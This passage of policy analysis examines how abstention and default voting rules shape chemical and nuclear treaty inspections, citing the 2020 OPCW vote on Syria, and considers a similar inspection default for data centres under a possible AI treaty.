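A government that finds the evidence inconclusive, or would rather not offend anyone, will often abstain. Abstaining helps the country asking for the inspection when the vote is on a challenge inspection, but helps the country under suspicion when it is on a nuclear inspection. FDD (2021), a US think tank, identified 38 of the chemical weapons organisation's 193 member states as frequent abstainers and complained that they made it harder to pass ordinary decisions, which need two-thirds of the council.

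In 2020, countries voted on a decision about Syria's chemical weapons after investigators found "reasonable grounds to believe" that government forces had carried out several attacks. Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* gives the vote as 29 to 3, with 9 abstentions. The decision needed the support of two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes, so it would have failed if two supporters had abstained, even with only three countries opposing it.

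Neither inspection rule has been tested much in practice. The nuclear treaty is not in force because several countries that must ratify it first, including the US and China, have not done so. Challenge inspections have been available since 1997, but Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called a request "uncharted territory" two years after a gas attack on the Syrian town of Douma killed about 43 people.

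So a favourable default does not ensure that anyone will use it. A government may fear that its target will retaliate by requesting an inspection too, or that a failed inspection will make the accusation look false. It may also prefer a less confrontational route, such as the investigation in Syria. Supporters of challenge inspections could reply that the threat of one deters cheating, and the lack of requests can't settle whether it does. But there is no sign so far that countries rush to harass each other with inspections when the rules make them easy to get.

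An AI treaty could adopt the same default, so that inspectors visit a suspicious data centre unless three-quarters of the members object. Governments might accept this more readily than a similar rule for halts, because an inspection costs a developer much less. But data centre inspectors would depend much more on the company's own records than chemical inspectors do, because chemical inspectors can take samples and look for traces of a banned agent.
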